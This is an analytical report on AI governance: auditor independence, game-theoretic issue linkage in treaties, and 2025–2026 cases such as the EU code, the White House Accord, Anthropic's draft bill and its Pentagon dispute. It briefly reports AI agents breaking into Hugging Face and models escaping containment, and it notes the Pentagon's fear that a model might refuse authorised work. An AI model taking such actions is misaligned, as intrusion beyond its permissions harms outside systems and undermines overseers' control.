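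Readers who have to rely on METR also need to know how independent it is. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence, but a less established evaluator might have kept quiet.

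A narrow audit requires less trust because the auditor follows a defined procedure to reach one figure, and a second auditor who repeated it should get nearly the same answer. METR, by contrast, had to weigh interviews, surveys and benchmarks against one another. Its staff disagreed about the result, and two honest evaluators with the same access could easily differ too.

The narrow audit has a smaller advantage in secrecy than it first appears to, because although Developer A publishes only a few percentages, its auditor has to read research code to check them. Developers may not want to publish even the percentages, since Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information. Still, a rival would not learn how to do capabilities research from knowing that Developer A uses 19% of its compute for it.

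Developers could reduce the trust that a wide assessment requires. Developer A could give a second evaluator the same access and publish both conclusions, though both evaluators might make the same mistake if they relied on data the developer had selected. It could also promise to release the redacted evidence after a year, when rivals would probably have found many of the same methods. thezvi suggests that Congress should see METR's full report and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. A specialised agency could instead read the report on the public's behalf, since legislatures are not especially good at keeping secrets.

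If a government only wants to decide whether to fine Developer A for breaking its cap, a compute audit is all it needs to pay for. To decide whether the cap is worth having, it also needs to know how fast Developer A's models are improving, including unreleased ones. If Developer A reported 19% every two weeks while its models kept improving at the old rate, the cap would be failing even if every audit was accurate.

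## Why negotiators link issues or keep them apart

A government that wants Developer A to keep its cap can pass a law or offer something in return. Governments that want limits from one another can only offer something in return, because no higher authority can make them sign an agreement or fine them for breaking it. Economists and political scientists therefore developed most of the theory of issue linkage by studying states. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) distinguishes three uses of linkage. Governments can settle several issues in a single bargain, punish a breach on one issue with sanctions on another, or threaten sanctions on one issue to make a country join an agreement on another.

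### Trading concessions

Suppose the government can speed up a permit for Developer A's next data centre and also wants the developer to stop lobbying against the audit bill. The table gives invented values for each part of a possible deal.

| | Developer A | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities research | −3 | +4 |
| Faster permit | +5 | −2 |
| End to the lobbying | −3 | +1 |
| Cap and permit together | +2 | +2 |
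| All three together | −1 | +3 |

Developer A won't accept the cap for nothing, and the government won't speed up the permit for nothing, but both gain from trading one for the other. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used this logic to argue that linkage could help countries reach agreements that benefit both sides, though in most of the well-known cases of their day, countries that were strong on one issue seemed to be using that strength to get their way on others.

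The lobbying shows how a package can become too large. If the government insists on all three parts, Developer A loses 1 and rejects the deal, so the government also loses the cap. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue can create, enlarge or destroy the room for a deal, and can also produce a one-sided gain for whoever has more power. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger got such a gain from Japan in the early 1970s by linking the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied, to limits on Japanese textile exports. Japan accepted a textile deal it disliked. Nixon and Kissinger refused to do the same to Taiwan and South Korea, although they had similar leverage there and officials urged them to use it.

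Governments could in principle avoid linking issues by paying cash for each concession, but Conconi notes that they rarely do. They also link issues less often than they should according to the simple theory, partly because a longer agenda takes longer to negotiate, especially among many countries. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) point out in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that Tollison, Willett and Sebenius had all stressed this drawback.

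A broad agreement can also be weak. Conconi describes a comparison of 14 European Union trade agreements and 14 United States ones. The European agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside World Trade Organization rules, such as labour standards, but many of them were not legally enforceable. A government could likewise claim credit for a ten-part deal with Developer A in which only the permit was binding.

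Packages can harm outsiders too. In one model that Conconi reviews, a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for concessions such as better environmental standards. The large country then has a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because that makes its offer more valuable. A government that offers faster permits in return for safety promises has a similar reason to let ordinary permits slow down.

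### Pooling the punishment

A government that has signed an agreement still has to decide whether to keep it. Breaking it usually brings a gain at once and a loss later, when the other side stops cooperating. If nobody else can punish a breach, cooperation on an issue holds only if:

one-time gain from cheating ≤ value of the future cooperation lost

Suppose two governments have a trade agreement and want to add a mutual limit on AI research. Each would gain 2 by cheating on trade but lose future trade worth 5, so the trade agreement holds. Each would gain 4 by cheating on the AI limit, because a hidden lead could be very valuable, but lose future cooperation worth only 2, so the AI limit fails on its own. Suppose the governments then agree that cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both. A government that cheats on one might as well cheat on the other, since it will lose both. It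 would gain 6 and lose 7, so both agreements hold.

| | Gain from cheating | Future cooperation lost | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| AI limit alone | 4 | 2 | No |
| Both, linked | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Both, linked, if the AI gain rises to 6 | 8 | 7 | No |

If a technical advance raises the gain from cheating on the AI limit to 6, as in the last row, the linked deal collapses, including a trade agreement that would have held by itself.

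Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, developed this reasoning for companies that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, applied it to governments. He calls the amount by which the punishment exceeds the gain from cheating "slack enforcing power". Trade's 3 units of slack are enough to support the AI limit when the punishment for breaking that limit falls 2 units short of the gain from cheating, but not when it falls 4 units short.

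Whether the slack is enough also depends on how patient the governments are. If a government values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, the year after at δ², and so on, then:

value of future cooperation = yearly benefit × δ / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.8, the figures above correspond to benefits of 1.25 a year from trade and 0.5 a year from the AI limit. The minimum δ is about 0.62 for a trade agreement to hold on its own, about 0.77 for the linked deal, and about 0.89 for the AI limit on its own. A government that expects to lose the next election might have a δ of 0.7, so it would keep a separate trade agreement but break a linked one.

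Linking two issues adds nothing if both are equally weak. If breaking either of two AI limits brings a developer a gain of 4 and a loss of 2, breaking both brings a gain of 8 and a loss of 4, so the developer still comes out ahead by breaking them. Conconi calls this an irrelevance result and traces it to Bernheim and Whinston. It applies when the parties are alike, the issues are alike, and the issues don't affect each other. So Developer A can't make its cap more credible by tying it to five other promises that it is just as tempted to break. It would have to tie the cap to something it badly wants to keep.

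Linking can still sustain two commitments that would each fail alone if a second loss hurts more than the first, or a second gain matters less. Suppose breaking either commitment brings a gain of 4 and a loss of 3.5, so neither holds alone. If a second gain is worth only 3 and a second loss counts as 4, breaking both brings a total gain of 7 and a total loss of 7.5, so both hold when linked. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, showed that companies can sometimes collude in every market this way when they couldn't in any single one. A government that could survive a trade dispute or an AI race, but not both at once, would be in the same position.

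Without such an interaction, linkage strengthens cooperation on one issue but weakens it on the one that was easier to enforce. Suppose the two governments want deeper tariff cuts, which would raise the gain from cheating on trade to 4.5 and the loss to 6. These cuts would hold in a separate agreement. Linking them to the AI limit would bring the total gain from cheating to 8.5 and the loss to 8, so the governments would have to settle for shallower cuts. Limão reached the same conclusion for independent trade and environmental policies in *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies*.

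Spagnolo nevertheless found that a single grand agreement is usually best. That conclusion is less useful for AI because his model leaves out negotiating costs and mistakes about who cheated. Even in the model, separate agreements can do better when cheating on two issues at once brings an extra gain. A government can remove that gain by handing the two issues to independent agencies that can't coordinate a breach. Giving trade and AI limits to different agencies might have this effect, though a head of government could probably still overrule both.

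Linking issues can also help bring countries into an agreement. A country outside an AI limit still benefits when others slow dangerous research, so it has little reason to join. Members can give it a reason by withholding trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts its parties' trade with non-members in the chemicals it covers. Governments that accept an AI limit could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to those that don't, if they could bear the lost sales.

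### False alarms and bad years

We have assumed so far that each government knows whether the other cheated. An AI limit is harder to check, since mislabelled projects alone could put Developer A's true share several percentage points above the reported one. Inspectors looking for such errors will sometimes accuse a country that has done nothing wrong.

Suppose first that cheating on the AI limit gains only 1.5, so that both agreements would hold separately. A false alarm about the AI limit would then end cooperation worth 2 if the agreements are separate, but 7 if they are linked. In this case, linking gives the governments no benefit and adds the risk of losing trade over a mistake.

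At the original gain of 4, the AI limit needs the link, but the link carries the risk that a false alarm will end the whole deal although both governments have complied. Let p be the chance of this happening. An honest government can expect only 7 × (1 − p) from future cooperation, while cheating still brings 6. If p is above 1/7, or about 14%, each government does better by cheating and the deal collapses. False alarms therefore weaken the deterrent as well as punishing governments that have complied.

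The governments can limit the damage from a false alarm by putting only part of the trade agreement at risk. Cheating on the AI limit gains 4 and ends AI cooperation worth 2, so the threat of losing trade worth another 2 is just enough to deter it. A false alarm would then end cooperation worth 4 instead of 7.

WTO members follow a cautious rule of this kind, analysed in *Limiting Cross-Retaliation when Punishment is Limited* (Chisik and Onder, 2010). A government that wins a dispute should first retaliate in the same sector. It may turn to other sectors, and then to other agreements, only if the narrower response would be impractical or ineffective. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador to suspend some intellectual property rights in a dispute with the European Union over bananas, because restricting European goods would have hurt Ecuador more than Europe.

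The risk from false alarms also depends on whether they occur together. If each of two linked issues has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the deal has a 10% chance of at least one when the alarms always coincide, and a 19% chance when they are independent. Chisik (2009) argued that poor observability causes needless trade disputes and unjustified retaliation, and that this is a reason to keep sectors apart only when the errors are imperfectly correlated. A mistake about AI research would rarely coincide with one about tariffs, so linking those two is risky on his account.

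Governments also leave agreements because circumstances change, even when no one has cheated. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, give the example of Brexit. Britain would arguably have liked to keep free trade in goods and drop free movement of workers, but European Union membership didn't allow a partial exit. A country in that position may stay to keep the part it likes, which protects its partners from losing everything when one issue turns out badly.

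In one kind of model of issue linkage, each of two countries has a good or a bad outcome on each of two issues. Suppose each outcome is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others, and a country gains 10 from a good outcome and loses 4 from a bad one. A country leaves any agreement under which it loses more than it gains.

- With separate agreements, each issue survives only if both countries have a good outcome on it, which is a one in four chance. Two such agreements are worth 2 × 10 / 4 = 5 to each country.
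- With a package, a country leaves only if both its outcomes are bad, so each country stays with a probability of 3/4. The package is worth 3/4 × (1/4 × 20 + 1/2 × 6) = 6.

If a bad outcome means a loss of 8, the package is worth only 4.5 while the separate agreements are still worth 5, because the package now holds countries to terms that hurt them badly. The paper's published version, *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2023), concludes that separate agreements do better when uncertainty is large enough. *Take one or more at a time?* (Stähler and Vaaßen, 2025) found that shocks common to both countries strengthen the case for separation.

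Few issues are as uncertain as the pace of AI, so these results favour a separate AI limit, but only if it can hold by itself. Accepting five units of trade and no AI limit may be safe, but a government that considers uncontrolled AI research a catastrophe would reasonably put its trade at more risk to get a limit.

### Evidence from real negotiations

The theory predicts that linkage helps countries reach agreements. Testing this is difficult because negotiations that fail leave no treaty to study. Paul Poast, in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), collected data on failed alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with a database of signed alliances. He then matched negotiations in which a government offered trade concessions with similar ones without such an offer. The offers made agreement substantially more likely.

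Matching can account only for differences that Poast could measure. A government that badly wanted an alliance, for example, might have offered trade and also compromised on everything else. His result also concerns whether agreements are signed, rather than whether they are kept. In a second study, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), he looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Their allies are often tempted to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those with other alliances. This fits the idea of pooled punishment, although allies may have offered trade mainly to the buffer states they already meant to defend.

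Linkage can also change who lobbies. Christina Davis, in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), studied American negotiations with Japan and Europe over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Japan and Europe were more likely to open their farm markets when the negotiating framework tied agriculture to industrial goods. Their industrial exporters then had a reason to press for concessions that farmers opposed. Similarly, construction firms that wanted work on Developer A's data centre would have a reason to support a cap tied to the permit.

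### Nixon, Kissinger and the arms talks

When Nixon became president in January 1969, his administration wanted progress on Vietnam and the Middle East before committing to strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. In a policy statement later published in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, Nixon wrote that "the great issues are fundamentally interrelated". He said he did not want artificial links between specific details, but he did not believe that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could continue together for long.

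Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969*, told Nixon that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had been impressed by how deliberately the administration moved. It had started with the Middle East, gone on to Vietnam, and only then offered the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened that November.

The United States seems to have gained little from the delay. The Soviet Union kept supplying North Vietnam, and Washington went ahead with the arms talks anyway. The delay also did harm, because the United States deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles before the two sides had agreed on anything.

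Both governments later kept the issues apart when linking them would have endangered SALT. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII* documents how they settled a 1970 crisis over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba without abandoning the talks. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that American forces were mining North Vietnam's harbours. The Soviet leaders protested but still received him and signed the SALT agreements on 26 May.

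Ending cooperation over a breach also hurts the government that ends it. To punish the United States over Vietnam, the Soviet leaders would have had to give up an arms agreement they wanted. A linked threat has little effect if everyone can see that the government making it would rather not carry it out. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that a government always punishes a breach it discovers.

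Linking more closely related issues worked better. *Nixon and Arms Control*, an edited collection of White House recordings, presents the two SALT agreements as the result of a three-year effort to link offensive and defensive weapons. One froze missile launchers for five years, and the other restricted missile defences. These issues affect each other directly, because a country facing better defences has a reason to build more missiles. Soviet conduct in Vietnam did not affect the value of an arms limit in this way. By this standard, Developer A's cap belongs in the same agreement as access to its compute records, because each is worth more with the other, but its lobbying on unrelated matters belongs outside it.

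### The Iran nuclear deal

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal deliberately kept other issues out of it. Iran agreed, among other things, that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions related to its nuclear programme. The deal did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in the region, and the United States kept separate sanctions for those. President Barack Obama's administration argued that Iran's other conduct would be more dangerous if it had a nuclear weapon, so the nuclear programme should be dealt with first.

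President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He complained that the deal did nothing about missiles or Iran's regional conduct, but he also objected to the nuclear terms, including their expiry dates and the rules on inspection. His secretary of state then set out twelve demands, which included ending support for Hezbollah and withdrawing Iranian forces from Syria. Iran rejected the demands, began to exceed the nuclear limits in 2019, and started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021.

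Iran's compliance didn't protect the deal from an American government that judged Iran's conduct as a whole, which gives some support to the view that a narrow deal cannot survive a bad relationship. But the wider approach had achieved neither missile limits nor nuclear ones by 2021. A broader agreement might have had more support in Washington in 2018, but Iran would have had to sign it, and its leaders had insisted on limiting the talks to the nuclear programme.

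### Russia and New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, was also narrow. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and gave each side up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty did not make these obligations depend on peace in Europe. On 21 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. President Vladimir Putin accused the West of trying to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites in those circumstances.

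So a government can link issues even when the agreement it signed keeps them apart. The war was plainly the main reason, though there was some connection with the treaty's subject, because Putin also accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack bases used by Russia's strategic bombers.

Russia withheld inspections and data but said it would respect the limits on weapons until the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States did the same in response. Without these checks, each government had to rely more on its own intelligence, and a suspected breach would have been harder to confirm or rule out. A developer in a dispute with its regulator over something else might likewise keep to its cap but refuse to let the auditor in.

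This favours putting the checks where a dispute is least likely to disrupt them. For example, Developer A's auditor could keep copies of the compute logs outside the company, so that it would still have the earlier records if its access ended. It wouldn't get new logs, but it could say exactly when the evidence stopped.

### What treaty law assumes

If governments don't specify in a treaty whether its parts are linked, the default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties treat it largely as a package. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of the rules as binding custom.

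Under Article 44, a state that uses a treaty's exit clause normally has to leave the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. The same applies to most other legal grounds for ending or suspending a treaty. If a ground concerns only particular clauses, a state must confine itself to those clauses when three conditions hold:

1. The parties can apply the rest of the treaty without them.
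2. Accepting them was not an essential basis of another party's consent to the treaty as a whole.
3. Continuing with the rest would not be unjust.

The second condition matters most for a package deal. If a government accepted an AI limit only because it came with lower tariffs, the tariffs were essential to its consent, so nobody can remove them and still hold the government to the rest of the deal.

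Under Article 60, when one party to a two-country treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty in whole or in part. A breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty without a legal ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A report that arrives a week late would rarely qualify. In a treaty with many parties, the others can respond by unanimous agreement, while a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as secret rearmament could under a disarmament treaty. A secret training run might have that effect under a treaty that limits AI.

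In the earlier example, a single treaty on trade and AI would therefore let the victim of a serious breach of the AI limit suspend the tariff cuts as well. With two treaties, Article 60 would let it suspend only the one on AI. It could still withhold the tariff cuts as a countermeasure, but its response would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

The rules had limited influence on the Iran deal and New START. The United States regarded the Iran deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty, which made it easier for Trump to leave. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice if "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" of the treaty had jeopardised a party's supreme interests. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid, but inspections did not resume.

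Clear wording still helps governments that want to keep an agreement, because Article 60 lets them replace its default rule with their own. Two governments that needed only a partial link could agree that if one breached the AI limit and a second inspection confirmed it, the other could suspend tariff cuts up to a fixed value. The rest of the trade agreement would stay in force.

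## How AI agreements have tied commitments together or kept them apart

Since 2025, governments and AI developers have had to choose several times whether to bundle commitments or keep them separate. None of the five cases here involves a cap like Developer A's, but in each, the choice affected what the parties got.

### The EU code and its three chapters

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

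These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice with detailed ways to meet them. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign all three or only some.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly an overreach" and objected that other parts would harm innovation. Meta did not sign any of the code, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

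Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. The easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the law is to sign a chapter and follow it. xAI can do this for safety, but it has to find another adequate way to prove that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, as the Commission notes next to xAI's name in its list of signatories. Meta has to do so for all its duties. The Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps, and it warned that they might receive more requests for information.

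The difference became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had said that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed the code, and it must consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. xAI can therefore expect to be treated as a signatory on safety but as a non-signatory on copyright. It remains to be seen whether a full signatory will fare better than xAI when both have made the same mistake.

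xAI chose to sign the safety chapter, the longest and most demanding of the three, even though separate chapters could let companies pick the easiest commitments. But its signature is weak evidence of how good its safety work is, since xAI still got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later.

The Commission has also kept its other disputes with xAI apart from the code. In December 2025 it fined X, the social network that xAI then owned, €120 million, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Both cases were brought under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and neither depended on which chapters of the code xAI had signed.

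If the code had been all or nothing, xAI might have accepted the copyright chapter to get the benefits of the safety chapter, or joined Meta in signing nothing. Its public objections make the second more likely. The Commission could let companies choose because the law behind the code covered the chapters they didn't sign.

### The White House Accord

No such law backed the White House Accord, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes Trump as saying that he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it.

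The Accord is one page long. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the signatories wrote that every company developing and deploying frontier models should have "robust internal processes and controls", and set out four layers. On 3 December, officials met the companies again and agreed on dates, which CNA lists. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes more of the White House statement about the first layer in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

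| Layer | What the signatories described in September | What they agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment in training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
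| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversees the reports of the internal team and the auditor | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

Board oversight, reporting and outside checks make sense as a package, because a board committee has little to oversee without reports, and the reports are more credible when an outsider has checked them. The limits on offensive and defensive weapons in SALT were linked in a similar way.

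The December dates also partly address the complaint that nobody can falsify "believe" and "should", because on 1 January 2027 anyone can ask a signatory whether it has an auditor. Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards. The auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be checking its own work.

Mondaq notes that the Accord imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The companies under audit will therefore write the standards for the audit. Auditors will check whether controls work "as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it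 intended.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks. WSVN also reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, which helps explain why all six could sign.

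The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Until Congress does that, a company that misses a date risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The package also doesn't cover the pace of research, so Developer A could sign the Accord, meet every date and keep using 64% of its compute to make its models more capable.

### Anthropic's draft bill

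A federal law could supply the missing penalties, but some members of Congress want something in return for their votes. In its draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, Anthropic offered them limits on state law through preemption, meaning that federal rules would replace state rules on the same subject. Those state rules include California's SB 53, which can already make a developer liable for ignoring its own safety framework.

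Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the most detailed public defence of the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces with objections. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its policy ideas as legislative text. He said preemption in AI safety should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and compared it with federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The draft left states free to legislate on child protection and whistleblowers, preserved their common law on liability, and favoured them in ambiguous cases.

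His main argument was that a bill needs votes from some members of Congress who have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level, so it has to address their concerns to move forward. This is the standard case for linking issues, but it holds only if the votes are worth the concessions. thezvi thought the federal standard in the draft was too weak to justify overriding any state laws.

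Much of the disagreement was about the power to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and would support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino compared this with emergency powers over workplace safety and chemical risks. thezvi replied that the government should be able to take the model down before arguing the case, since some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He added that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also worried that the developer would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information inside the company. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

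They also disagreed about how much harm should trigger the rules. Anthropic had taken its threshold from California law. thezvi objected that nothing would happen without $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, which would have excluded the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The objection seems too harsh on one point, because Cimino said the draft separately required developers to report when a model escaped its containment and entered outside systems. But a duty to report is much weaker than a power to intervene, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

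thezvi did welcome a provision that would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release. He would hardly have noticed this if he had judged the bill only by who wrote it.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the two sides' disagreement. Suppose current state rules provide 4 units of protection and stay in force if Congress passes nothing. Adding a federal safety law to the state rules would raise the total to 7. If the federal law replaced some of the state rules, the total would be only 5, or 6 if the federal standard were strong.

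| Bill | Chance of passing | Protection if it passes | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules alone | 20% | 7 | 4.6 |
| Safety rules with preemption, modest standard | 50% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Safety rules with preemption, strong standard | 50% | 6 | 5.0 |
| Safety rules alone, in a friendlier Congress | 40% | 7 | 5.2 |

On these figures, preemption is worth accepting only in return for a strong standard, which is the condition Anthropic says it has set since 2024. thezvi also thinks Anthropic offered its compromise at the wrong time, because he expected the coming elections to make Congress more willing to act. He cited Meta's withdrawal of $25 million of the $65 million it had put into campaigning on AI in the midterms, and a lawsuit in which eight states had asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing more advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Republicans lost seats in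 November, which makes the case for waiting stronger than it looked in October, although a separate bill might still fail because Trump could veto it.

Anthropic's promised revision would clarify that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. Cimino also said Anthropic planned to publish proposals soon on requirements for independent evaluators. He said only that the company was looking into options for incident reporting and for how the government might adjust the pace of development. Amodei published his outline of a federal law in November, and none of its five principles limits state law. Congress will probably return to preemption anyway, because the members who want it still have votes.

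Before supporting a bill like this one, Developer A would have to ask whether preemption would cancel the audit bill it lobbies against. If so, observers could infer little about its motives from its support for federal safety rules.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government tied its business to Anthropic dropping two commitments that limited how customers may use Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the history as Anthropic told it to the court. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

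The dispute became public in February 2026, when Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March, Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The designation barred the department's contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, so it affected customers who had no objection to the two limits. The department could instead have only stopped buying Claude itself and chosen another supplier.

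Anthropic argues that the department punished it for what it had said about AI safety by misusing laws meant for hostile foreign suppliers. The department says it cannot rely on a model whose maker might prevent lawful military work. Two courts have reached different conclusions, partly because they were considering different laws.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and she struck down one designation. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

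On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would refuse work the department considered authorised. The two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

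Her argument is more convincing as policy, whatever the right reading of the law. A buyer has much less to fear from a restriction that the supplier announces than from one it hides. If the government treats the two alike, suppliers have less reason to be open. The majority also had a point, because a department that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work, and Anthropic can change Claude in later versions.

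On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The designation remains in force as long as the September ruling stands, but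 it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has also backed the Pentagon, pointing the court to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. This is an unusual kind of bundling because it uses a company's candour about danger as a reason to distrust its product. If the argument worked, other developers would learn to warn less about the dangers of their own models.

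Anthropic gave up a large customer to keep these two limits. By Guzman's reasoning, it deserves more credit for keeping them than for keeping any promise that required no sacrifice. Yet in February, as this dispute was breaking out, it dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were missing. Anyone who had tried to predict one decision from the other would have been wrong. The pressures were different, since keeping the pause pledge could have made Anthropic fall behind its competitors, while keeping the two limits lost it military business.

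Developer A's cap would be less likely to provoke this kind of dispute because it doesn't restrict what customers do with a finished model. A defence ministry might still object if the cap delayed a model it wanted.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI safety while their governments fought over chips. The same people handle both issues, though they have described the safety talks as separate from the rivalry. In September 2026, the two sides discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but American officials had announced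 plans for an incident line beforehand.

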